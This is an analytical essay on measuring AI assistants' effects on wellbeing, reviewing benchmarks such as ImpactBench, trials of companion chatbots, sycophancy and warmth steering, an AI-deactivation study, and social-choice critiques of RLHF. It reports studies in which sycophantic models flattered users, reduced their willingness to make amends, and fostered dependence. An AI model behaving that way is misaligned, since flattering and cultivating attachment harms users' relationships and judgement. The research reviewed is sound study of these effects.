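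The Global Flourishing Study surveys more than 200,000 people in over twenty countries every year. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) summarises the study's approach as six domains: happiness and life satisfaction, physical and mental health, purpose, character, relationships and finances. In the first results, Indonesia came top and Japan last. But Japan is above Indonesia in the World Happiness Report, which ranks countries by a single question about life as a whole. So which country is doing better depends on whether one counts character and purpose separately or trusts people to weigh them when they judge their own lives. Cultural differences in how people answer surveys probably explain some of the gap too.

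Ruan and colleagues want developers and investors to judge AI by a "return on flourishing", the improvement a system causes relative to its costs and risks. They admit they have no empirical basis for their weights and haven't tested the framework in the field. Their most useful proposal is to stop gains in one domain from offsetting serious losses in another, such as higher earnings making up for the collapse of people's friendships. This would protect the thousand dependent users better than a WELLBY total does, though someone would still have to decide how large a loss counts as serious.

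Governments face the same choices. In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, UN member states asked for a limited set of indicators of sustainable development to complement GDP. In May 2025, the Secretary-General appointed an independent expert group, chaired by the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig, to recommend them. Even with a short list, countries will still have to decide what to do when one indicator rises and another falls.

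### What the surveys have found about AI

Household panels, which interview the same people year after year, are one way to look for AI's effects on people's lives. In *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers*, Giuntella, König and Stella (2025) used a German panel covering 2000 to 2020 to compare workers in occupations that AI could affect a great deal with workers in less exposed ones, before and after AI began to spread. On average, they found no clear effect on life satisfaction or mental health, and some improvement in physical health. When they used workers' own reports of exposure instead, they found small declines in satisfaction with life and work.

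Those two results are hard to reconcile. Working in an occupation exposed to AI is different from using it, and people who are unhappy at work may be more inclined to notice it. The bigger limitation is that the panel ended two years before ChatGPT appeared, so it covers industrial and office software more than anything like today's assistants.

Many specialists in well-being don't claim to know AI's overall effect on it either. In February 2025 the World Wellbeing Panel, a group of mostly academic researchers, was asked whether it agreed that advances in AI since 2000 had improved human well-being overall. *Artificial intelligence and wellbeing* (Barrington-Leigh, Frijters and colleagues, 2025) reports that 17 of the 26 who answered neither agreed nor disagreed, while five disagreed and four agreed. Benjamin and Heffetz, two panel members who had worked together on how people use scales,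 gave different answers. Heffetz answered "Who knows?", while Benjamin completely agreed, because AI had raised productivity, which generally improves lives.

In comments published by Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, the 17 gave different reasons for their answer. David Blanchflower, an economist at Dartmouth, said there was little evidence either way. Arthur Grimes of Victoria University of Wellington came closer to saying that AI had had no effect, arguing that well-being depends mostly on relationships, health, living standards and freedom, and that AI had not materially changed any of these. Others saw large benefits and large harms and couldn't say which were greater. Paul Frijters of the London School of Economics disagreed with the statement, partly because well-being had declined since 2010, but he called this a guess, and much else has happened since then.

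The statement was also so broad that some panellists were thinking of chatbots and others of the algorithms that select posts on social media, which several blamed for harming young people. The vote is more than a year and a half old, a long time for this technology. Still, it is a useful warning against claiming that the surveys have settled the matter.

### A standard for measuring effects on people

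A company could collect better evidence about its own product. In 2020, IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes technical standards, issued a procedure for this called IEEE 7010. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who served on the group that wrote the procedure, describe it in their paper *IEEE 7010*. It is a recommended practice, so companies are not obliged to follow it.

The maker of a warm assistant would first list and interview the people it might affect, including those who don't use it, such as users' friends. The maker would then choose indicators, preferably ones that researchers have already validated, from twelve domains including health, community, work and satisfaction with life. Before launch, it would survey future users and a statistically similar group of other people. After launch, it would survey both groups again, change the product in response and repeat the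 process.

Estimating a product's effect depends largely on the comparison group. If users' loneliness rises by 0.3 points over a year and the comparison group's rises by 0.2, the maker can attribute 0.1 to the product, but only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That may not hold, because people who seek out a warm chatbot may already be drifting away from their friends. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to attribute changes to a particular product, but argue that companies should improve the measurement rather than give up on it. That is reasonable, though there were no examples of anyone using the standard when they wrote.

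### Scoring the assistant's behaviour

By the time a study has followed people for a year, the company will probably have replaced the model. Testing how a model behaves is much quicker. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) describes the most ambitious attempt at this so far, led by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and other American universities.

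ImpactBench has 809 metrics, each naming one behaviour that experts or earlier benchmarks classify as good or bad for users. For each metric, a language model writes three situations, each with a version for a teenager and a version for an adult. A second model plays the user in a six-turn conversation with the assistant being tested, and a third judges whether the behaviour occurred. Testing ten assistants this way produced 48,540 conversations. The assistants showed good behaviours in 68.7% of the tests for them, but avoided bad behaviours in only 53.1% of the tests for those. They did worst on learning, where they avoided harmful behaviours, such as doing a student's thinking for them, in 16.3% of tests.

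ImpactBench uses simulated users, so it doesn't measure real people's lives. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* explains that the scores come from stress tests and don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use or directly measure effects on users. For example, a model that passes a test of supporting users' agency hasn't been shown to make anyone more autonomous. The researchers are less careful on the project's website, where they criticise most benchmarks for testing a model's abilities and ignoring its effects on users, which suggests that ImpactBench measures those effects.

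The scores are still useful if other evidence connects the behaviour to an outcome. If trials established that flattery leaves people lonelier, a designer could use ImpactBench to find out which models flatter. Without such evidence, the designer is relying on the judgement of whoever wrote the metric. For example, one metric penalises models for inviting the user to come back, and nearly every model failed it, with a pass rate of 1.7%. Such an invitation could be a trick to increase use, or it could be what a good tutor says at the end of a lesson.

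The automated judge matched the majority of expert human reviewers in 83.3% of the cases checked, but the reviewers didn't always agree with each other. On the four metrics where several reviewers assessed the same conversations, pairs of reviewers agreed only 44% to 73% of the time, depending on the metric. They agreed least on whether an assistant was helping someone learn step by step.

Like the indexes of human lives, ImpactBench gives rankings that depend on how its measures are weighted. Two of its source benchmarks supply 183 of the 349 metrics for undesirable behaviour, so they carry more than half the weight in a simple average. On that average, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranks second of the ten models at avoiding such behaviour, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 ranks fourth. When Archiwaranguprok and colleagues gave each benchmark equal weight, the two models swapped places. The project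 therefore does not name a best model. That is sensible, but a parent who wants to choose one will have to decide on the weights.

In one of the conversations, a simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra to help choose between a secure but stagnant job and a better one in a more expensive city, further from family and friends. Terra set out the considerations, but when the user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, it recommended turning the offer down. The researchers class this as a failure because the assistant made a decision that belonged to the user. A desire theorist could reply that the user got what they asked for. Researchers could give some real people a verdict and others only the considerations, then ask them all a year later how their lives were going.

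## What controlled trials of AI use have found

A survey a year later would be informative only if the people who got a verdict had started out much like the people who got the considerations. Letting users choose would spoil the comparison, because those who demand a verdict may already be more anxious. Most claims about chatbots and loneliness have the same problem. Dunigan Folk, who found that chatbot use and loneliness each predict the other over time, told 404 Media that other changes in people's lives could be causing both.

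A randomised trial deals with this by assigning people to conditions by chance. A divorce might make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot, but a coin toss will put about as many divorced people in one group as in the other. The same goes for every other trait, including those nobody thought to measure. If the groups then diverge by more than chance would usually produce, the condition is the likely cause. Researchers often express the size of the effect in standard deviations (SDs), so that they can compare results from different scales:

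$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{average change in treated group} - \text{average change in comparison group}}{\text{standard deviation at the start}}$$

An effect of 0.1 SD on loneliness would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th or the 54th. How to interpret this effect depends on what the comparison group was doing, which varies a lot across trials of AI companionship.

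### Companions and loneliness

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks. Because every participant was assigned to use ChatGPT, the trial can't show whether it caused either change. The researchers point out that holidays or a change of season could explain the fall in loneliness.

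The trial can compare versions of the chatbot with each other. People with either voice ended up less lonely than people with text, though by at most about 0.05 SD. The researchers adjusted for how long people spent with the chatbot, which makes even this comparison less reliable, because the voices themselves led people to spend longer. Participants averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. Someone who types for six minutes a day is therefore keener than most of the text group, while someone who talks to the engaging voice for six minutes is typical of that group. Adjusting for time therefore means comparing different kinds of people, which randomisation is supposed to prevent.

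Participants who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the month, even after accounting for how lonely they were at the start. But they chose how long to use it, so this is the kind of correlation that Folk warned about.

Two other trials included people who had no chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, there was no significant difference in loneliness or social health. This is weak evidence that Replika has no effect, because the trial could easily have missed a small one. With about 78 people in each group, an effect must be around 0.45 SD or larger for a simple comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting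 it, and few ten-minute daily activities reduce loneliness that much.

Guingrich and Graziano found that people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike were more likely to say it had improved their relationships with family and friends. But these people scored no better on a separate scale of social health. They may have noticed an improvement that the scale missed, or they may have been wrong about their relationships.

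The second trial, at the University of British Columbia (UBC), randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text a fellow student they didn't know, chat with a supportive AI "friend" called Sam, or write one sentence a day in a journal. After two weeks, only the students who had texted another person were less lonely, according to UBC's announcement, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Sam did no better than the journal, even though it expressed more empathy than the human partners. The announcement gives no effect sizes, and Li (2025) calls the evidence initial in the thesis that reports the trial, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*.

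Students did report less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling, so a hedonist could reasonably count those conversations as good for them. The researchers also warn against applying the result to everyone. First-year students are surrounded by other people who want friends. The man who has moved to a new city is lonely for similar reasons but has fewer people to text, and an isolated elderly person may have none.

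Chatbots built for treatment have done better. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, developed by researchers at Dartmouth. The trial gave half of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder access to Therabot for four weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. Among those with depression, symptoms fell by about 6 points on a 27-point scale with Therabot and by under 3 points on the waiting list, a difference of more than 0.8 SD. That is a large effect, but a waiting list is a weak comparison because people on it know they are getting nothing. Staff also monitored the conversations for safety. The result is little evidence about unmonitored general-purpose assistants, but it suggests that talking to a machine can help.

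### Liking and wanting

General-purpose assistants have been getting friendlier. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, simulating emotion, claiming to have lived through events and showing an interest in a bond with the user. Scores rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale.

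To find out how this affects people, the researchers needed versions of one assistant that differed only in warmth. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and they found a direction in those numbers that separates relationship-seeking answers from cold, formal ones. They could make the model warmer or colder in measured steps by adding or subtracting a multiple of that direction while it wrote its replies.

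Researchers made five versions of Meta's openly available Llama-3.1-70B model, ranging from −1 (coldest) through 0 (unmodified) to +1 (warmest). In one trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In another, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

The researchers were interested in a distinction from the study of addiction between liking, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, and wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but people can keep wanting something they like less and less, as in the extreme case of Parfit's addict.

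After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings had fallen for the relationship-seeking versions and risen for the relationship-avoiding ones by roughly equal amounts. People found the two about equally helpful throughout. A company that collected engagement ratings after only one conversation would have overestimated the lasting gap by a factor of nearly three.

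By contrast, participants' wanting of the AI increased. Each week they rated how sad they felt when conversations ended, and these ratings rose by about 2 points a week overall, and somewhat faster with warmer versions. At the end of the month, people who had talked to a warm version were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a reserved one, one more would follow that pattern.

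The gap between liking and wanting seems real, but it isn't large. The warm versions were still slightly more engaging at the end of the trial. The increase in sadness came mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access, and feeling a bit sad when something ends doesn't make someone dependent on it. Participants could also choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. 44% did, but people with warm versions were not significantly more likely to do so than people with reserved ones. The largest group, 45% of participants, came to like and want the AI more at the same time.

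Ratings peaked when warmth was set to around +0.5 and dropped at +1, where the AI's displays of emotion may have put people off. Attachment peaked at about the same setting, so a company that kept adding warmth until its ratings stopped improving would end up close to the setting that makes people most attached. Kirk and colleagues put the median model released in 2025 at 0.28.

To measure whether people were better off, the researchers combined standard questionnaires into one score for emotional health and another for social health. Over the month, the warm versions made a difference of 0.00 SD to emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 SD to social health (−0.02 to 0.10). Because the trial was so large, these results are more informative than those from the Replika trial. They make it unlikely that warmth did the average person much good or harm within four weeks.

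Kirk and colleagues go further and say that four weeks of AI use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. The evidence for this is weaker, because the only people who hadn't used the AI for four weeks were in the other trial, and participants weren't randomly assigned to one trial or the other. In that comparison, people who discussed British politics with the AI every weekday ended up with better emotional health, by 0.09 SD, than people who had one conversation, but people who discussed their feelings did not. The researchers did randomise the topic within the month-long trial, and the emotional conversations left people slightly worse off than the political ones, by 0.06 SD. This may only mean that talking to an AI about one's problems every day is a poor use of time.

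### Assistants that agree too much

Sycophancy is excessive agreement or flattery, whereas a warm assistant can still tell someone they are wrong. The ratings from Claude users couldn't show how the same people would have rated a less agreeable assistant.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict, such as leaving someone out, and discussed it over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had told the model to treat the user's behaviour as justified for some people and as unjustified for the others. People with the agreeable version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. The effects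 were larger in the other two experiments, in which people imagined themselves in a written dilemma.

Participants nevertheless preferred the agreeable AI. They rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. These results come from an earlier report of two of the experiments, covering 1,604 people, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under the same title. A company that trained its model on such ratings would be training it to make users less willing to apologise.

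It isn't clear how much of the difference came from flattery, because the comparison AI wasn't neutral. If it pushed people to apologise more than they otherwise would have, the same half-point gap would appear. In the live experiment, the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. They measured what people intended immediately after the chat, but didn't check whether anyone apologised later or whether a friendship suffered.

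In one of the experiments with written dilemmas, 804 participants read replies that varied independently in tone and content, so a friendly reply might still tell the reader they were wrong. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. This suggests that a designer could keep the warm assistant's reassuring manner and drop the flattery, at least in a single reply.

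*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026), a follow-up, added a neutral assistant and lasted longer. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no AI. Those with an AI had twelve conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters, mostly unwise things they were considering.

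Participants generally still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale (0.19 SD) among those who used the sycophantic AI than among those who used the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic AI were also less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 (0.20 SD), although they spent just as much time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that friends seem like harder work when compared with an AI that understands everything without effort. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to the sycophantic AI did expect to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand them.

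These results should worry designers somewhat, but they are a selection from mixed findings. Three of the trial's four primary outcomes showed no significant effect: how understood people felt by other humans, their intellectual humility, and whether they rated themselves above average. The sycophantic AI also made no detectable difference to people's general mood. Satisfaction with social life was an exploratory measure. Because the figures above compare one AI with another, we can't tell from them whether people with the sycophantic AI were worse off than they would have been with none.

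In the last of their experiments, 500 people tried all three styles without labels and picked the one they most wanted to continue with. About 55% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but were no more likely than other participants to say it gave the most useful advice. Offering a menu of styles, as OpenAI does, respects users' choices but probably won't reduce sycophancy much.

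### Two weeks without AI

All the trials so far gave people an AI they might not otherwise have used in that way. Researchers can learn how AI already affects its regular users by taking it away, as economists did with Facebook. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 American ChatGPT users in May and June 2026. They assigned 306 to go without AI assistants for fourteen days and the other 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

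Few of these people were looking for a companion. About 84% said they used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3% of the collected conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. Even so, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, or about four percentile points for a typical participant. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference was 0.16 SD. People in the two-week group also reported more social support and met others in person more often, with no detectable change in how long they worked. Their emotional state and broader measures of well-being did not change significantly. A hedonist would see little reason here to give up AI, though a list theorist who counts friendship as a benefit might see some.

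One possible explanation, based on what participants reported, is that AI had been displacing everyday requests for help from other people. During the break, some asked a relative for a recipe or talked over an idea with a colleague instead of asking ChatGPT. About 8% of the written answers from the two-week group mentioned turning to people like this, though 42% reported little or no change in their social lives. If AI were displacing these requests, we would expect the heaviest users to benefit most from a break, and they didn't. People with older accounts did benefit more. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI had become a bigger part of these people's routines, which is plausible but needs to be tested separately.

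The main result is uncertain for several reasons. The researchers designed the trial to detect an effect of at least 0.3 SD, three times what they found. When a trial is too small to detect an effect reliably, it tends to reach significance only if chance exaggerates that effect, so the true effect may well be smaller. The reported p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.19 SD. Loneliness was also one of several primary outcomes, and the researchers didn't adjust its p-value for the others.

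By the end of the two weeks, 14% of the treated group and 26% of the comparison group had dropped out, and only 442 of the original 625 people answered the follow-up survey. If those who dropped out of the comparison group were the ones with busy social lives, those who remained would be lonelier than the group as a whole, and the break from AI would look better than it was. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data for drop-out and got similar estimates, but reweighting can only correct for differences they had measured.

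Everyone in the trial had also agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, so the result applies to people who can stop fairly easily. Someone who depends on ChatGPT to write emails in a second language might have refused, and two weeks without it could have left them more isolated.

Finally, people knew which group they were in. Those who had gone two weeks without AI, and would get $80 for it, may have wanted to believe that it had helped them. The comparison group's one-day break was meant to reduce this problem, but few people would expect a single day to change much. At the follow-up, the treated group reported using AI considerably less than the comparison group, but usage records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference. The records were too noisy to show that the self-reports were wrong, but they are a reason to be cautious about them. However, the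 treated group didn't report better moods, as they probably would have if they had just wanted to report a benefit. A small reduction in loneliness seems more likely than none, but another trial could easily find an effect half as large.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that developers should design assistants to support contact between people. They may be right, but they tested only removing every assistant at once. They didn't test whether an assistant that suggested asking a colleague would bring people together or just annoy them.

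### Longer periods and other people

None of these trials kept people in their assigned conditions for longer than four weeks. In the trial of warm and reserved models, the gap in engagement was closing by about 0.36 points per conversation. If that had continued, the reserved versions would have overtaken the warm ones about eleven conversations later, in the third week after the trial ended. The gap might equally have levelled off. Loneliness could grow slowly as people lose touch with friends, or fade as they get used to the technology. Ibrahim and colleagues say they don't know whether their effects would intensify or level off over months or years. Longer trials would help, but the models they test might be outdated by the time they finish. Even the three-week trial of sycophancy, which began in 2026, used a model from 2024. To estimate effects over decades, researchers have to rely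 on short-term signs that they hope will predict later outcomes.

The trials also followed only the people who took part. When someone who has given up ChatGPT asks his sister for a recipe, she may be delighted to hear from him or tired of being asked. When an AI persuades someone that she needn't apologise, her friend doesn't get an apology. With little extra effort, researchers could recruit each participant with a friend and survey both, though this would still miss effects on strangers.

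A harder problem is that a trial changes the lives of a few people while everyone around them carries on as before. Participants who went without AI could turn to relatives and colleagues who still used it and may have had more time to help as a result. If everyone stopped at once, more people would ask for help, and others might have less time to give it. If everyone kept using AI for years, people might lose the habit of asking each other for help, and someone who then stopped using AI might find that nobody was used to being asked. Researchers could capture some of these effects by randomly assigning whole schools or towns, or by comparing places that a technology reached at different times. But assistants are already almost everywhere, and Zhao and colleagues note that people who don't use AI are becoming harder to find. Taking an assistant away from a child for two weeks can't show how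 she would have grown up without one, because her friends, her school and most of her habits would stay the same.

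## Combining the interests of people who disagree

In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm models made no detectable difference to people's emotional health on average. That result could come from a design that affected nobody or from one that helped half its users and harmed the other half equally. To decide whether gains to some users justify losses to others, a designer needs a rule for combining them, a step economists call aggregation.

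Letting each user pick a style avoids some of these decisions, but one user's choice can't settle how much the assistant should consider everyone else's interests.

### Arrow's theorem and Sen's reply

Majority voting, the obvious rule, doesn't always identify a best option. Suppose three people must choose one of OpenAI's preset styles. From best to worst, Ann ranks them Friendly, Efficient, Cynical. Ben ranks them Efficient, Cynical, Friendly, and Cara ranks them Cynical, Friendly, Efficient. Two of the three prefer Friendly to Efficient, two prefer Efficient to Cynical, and two prefer Cynical to Friendly. Whichever style they choose, a majority would prefer a different one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

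In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule would do better. He considered rules that turn everyone's rankings into a single social ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that such a rule might have to meet:

- It works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle like the one above.
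- If everyone prefers one option to another, the social ranking agrees.
- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose every preference becomes society's preference regardless of what others want.
- The social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five when there are more than two options.

The theorem is less damaging if the rule doesn't need to meet one of its conditions, which is to handle every possible set of rankings. For example, people may differ only in how warm they want an assistant to be, with each person liking a design less the further it is from their favourite. Majority voting then never produces a cycle. But it won't help much with conflicts over who gets what, because it tends to be thoroughly inconsistent when each person simply wants a larger share (Sen, 1999, *The Possibility of Social Choice*).

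Sen's main reply is that Arrow gave his rules too little information. A ranking records that Ann prefers Friendly to Efficient, but not whether getting Efficient instead would make her miserable or barely affect her. Arrow left out this information because he thought it made no sense to compare one person's gain with another's. Many economists of the time agreed with Lionel Robbins, who had written that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind".

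Arrow's impossibility result still holds if we can measure how strongly each person feels but can't compare those measurements between people. Even crude comparisons can be enough to avoid it. If a designer can tell who is worst off under each option, she can choose the option whose worst-off person does best, breaking ties by looking at the next worst off. This rule meets all of Arrow's conditions once it is allowed to use those comparisons.

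Sen thinks people make such comparisons all the time. Hardly anyone doubts that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, and they can accept this without an exact exchange rate between his feelings and everyone else's. Similarly, the warm assistant cheers up 900,000 users, who gain 0.01 points each, but harms 1,000 dependent users, who lose 3 points each. A designer who simply adds these up gets 9,000 points gained and 3,000 lost. The gains are larger as long as a point matters less than three times as much to the dependent users as to the others, so she doesn't need to know the true ratio if she is confident that it is below three.

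Sen's reply therefore seems right about what makes aggregation possible, but it doesn't settle what to compare. We can compare people's feelings, resources or capabilities, and who is worst off may depend on which of these we compare.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding up that starts from choices under risk. It assumes that each person's preferences between gambles are consistent enough to follow from a utility, a number attached to each outcome, with people preferring whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. It also assumes that society's preferences are consistent in the same way, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone in it is. Harsanyi proved that society must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities:

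$$W(x) = w_1u_1(x) + w_2u_2(x) + \dots + w_nu_n(x)$$

If society must also favour any change that benefits someone and harms nobody, the weights are positive. The theorem still appears in work on AI. For example, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses it to justify considering only weighted sums.

The weights remain undetermined because a person's choices between gambles don't fix the scale of their utilities. We could record Ann's utilities from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1 without changing her choices, but we would then have to divide her weight by 100 to keep society's ranking the same. The assumptions don't determine which scale to use, so "give everyone equal weight" has no definite meaning until someone decides how to compare one person's utilities with another's, which Arrow had refused to do.

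The assumption about society is also open to question. Suppose two equally ill people need the only dose of a drug. A sum that weights them equally ranks giving the dose to the first patient the same as tossing a coin for it, but the economist Peter Diamond objected that the coin toss is fairer. Another objection is that a number that predicts someone's choices between gambles may not measure how well their life goes. A cautious person and a bold one could be equally well off but have quite different utilities. Harsanyi's argument makes a good case for some kind of sum, but it doesn't show that we should be adding up well-being.

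### Adding up or giving priority to the worse off

Utilitarians add up well-being and care only about the total. Sen objects that this ignores who has it. If a disability makes someone less able to turn income into enjoyment, a utilitarian dividing a fixed income would give that person a smaller share.

Prioritarians hold that a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is. One way to express this is to take the square root of each person's level of wellbeing before adding. Suppose one policy leaves two people at levels 9 and 1, while another leaves both at 4.5. The unequal policy has the larger sum, 10 against 9. But its square roots add up to 4, and the equal policy's add up to about 4.24, so a prioritarian who uses this formula prefers the equal policy.

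A serious argument against this involves one person choosing between a sure 4.5 and a coin toss that would leave her at 9 or 1. The toss offers more well-being on average, 5 against 4.5, and she may reasonably want to take it. A planner who applies the square root to her prospects would stop her for her own sake, which seems wrong. Prioritarians can answer that the case with two people is different, because the person who ends up at 1 gains nothing from the other person being at 9. That answer is convincing for two people, but it suggests that priority should apply to conflicts between people and not to risks that affect only the person taking them.

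A mild priority also protects people less than one might expect. Suppose the 900,000 users start at 7.5 out of 10, while the 1,000 who become dependent start at 4 and fall to 1.

| What the designer adds up | Gain to 900,000 users | Loss to 1,000 users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Levels | 9,000 | 3,000 |
| Square roots of levels | about 1,640 | 1,000 |
| Logarithms of levels | about 1,200 | about 1,390 |

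The warm design still scores higher under the square root, but leaving it alone scores higher under the logarithm, which gives stronger priority to the worse off. Both formulas are prioritarian, and the evidence about users doesn't determine which one a designer should use.

The formulas also depend on where the scale starts. Suppose we add 10 to every level in the two-person example, so that the unequal policy gives 19 and 11 and the equal one gives 14.5 to both. The gaps between people are the same as before, but the unequal policy now has the larger sum of square roots, about 7.68 compared with 7.62. A prioritarian who uses square roots therefore has to know what counts as zero well-being, and a survey that runs from 0 to 10 doesn't establish that. Roberts (2006) argues in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that this sort of difficulty is general. He concludes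 that even if levels and gains can both be compared between people, workable rules have to ignore a range of questions about distribution.

### How training on ratings aggregates preferences

RLHF also combines the preferences of people who disagree, in effect by the Borda count, though developers usually describe the process as prediction. The reward model gives every answer one score, even when half the raters love the answer and half hate it.

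Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain why it amounts to that voting rule. Let the Borda score of an answer be the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen rival:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \text{average over rivals } z \text{ of } P(y \succ z)$$

In an idealised version of the training, the developer knows what share of people prefer each answer in every pair and can give each answer any score. The scores that best fit the Bradley–Terry formula then put the answers in exactly the same order as their Borda scores.

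The proof is short. If the model predicts that an answer will win less often than it really does, raising its score improves the fit, and if it predicts too many wins, lowering the score does. The best fit is therefore the point where every answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \text{average over rivals } z \text{ of } \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_y - r_z)}}$$

The right-hand side rises whenever $r_y$ rises. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward, and the reverse.

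A Borda score favours answers that most people rank above most alternatives, even over an answer that a majority prefers. This may be a sensible way to handle disagreement. Critics reply that it rewards blandness, since an answer that some people love and others hate will do worse than one that nobody minds.

Scoring answers by their average win rate also breaks Arrow's fifth condition, that the ranking of two answers shouldn't depend on a third. Suppose 60% of people prefer a warm answer to a blunt one. The model then produces a clumsy paraphrase of the blunt answer, which everyone ranks just below the original. The warm answer beats each rival 60% of the time, so it scores 60%. The blunt answer beats the warm one 40% of the time and the paraphrase every time, so it scores 70% and wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about the warm and blunt answers. Language models often produce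 near-copies, so this could easily happen in training. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, though someone has to define "close".

Raters could exploit the rule too. If the 60% who prefer the warm answer pretended to like the paraphrase better than the blunt original, the blunt answer's score would fall to 40% and the warm one would win. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) identifies this incentive to misreport as a weakness of RLHF.

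Real reward models use one set of parameters to score every answer, so they can't give each answer an arbitrary score. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model can rank one answer above another that every rater prefers. This violates Arrow's third condition, which the idealised version satisfies.

### What comparisons can reveal about strength of feeling

A comparison records only which answer someone picked, not how much better it was for them. Suppose that for 60% of people, answer A is worth 1 and answer B is worth 0.9, while for the other 40%, A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. If everyone picks the answer that is worth more to them, A wins 60 to 40. But A's average value is 0.60 and B's is 0.94, so the winning answer benefits people much less on average.

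People are not so consistent in practice. Suppose each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the values of the two answers in place of their scores. The 60% hardly care, and choose A about 52.5% of the time. The 40% care a lot more, and choose A only about 27% of the time. In total, A wins

$$0.6 \times 0.525 + 0.4 \times 0.269 \approx 0.42$$

of comparisons, and B comes out ahead, as it should. Inconsistent choices carry information about how much people care, because people waver more when little is at stake for them.

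This result is encouraging for RLHF, but it depends on how consistently people choose. Consistency can be represented by a number β that multiplies every difference in value before the formula is applied, with a higher β meaning more consistent choices. In this example, A wins again once β is above about 16. The calculation also assumes that everyone has the same β. Real raters may choose inconsistently because they are tired or paid by the task, and a reward model would treat a careless rater as someone who doesn't mind much either way.

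Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how badly a method can do when it sees only such choices. They measure a method's distortion:

$$\text{distortion} = \text{worst case of } \frac{\text{highest average value any model could achieve}}{\text{average value the trained model achieves}}$$

A distortion of 1 is perfect. A distortion of 2 means that in the worst case people get half the value they could have had. The values people get all lie between 0 and 1.

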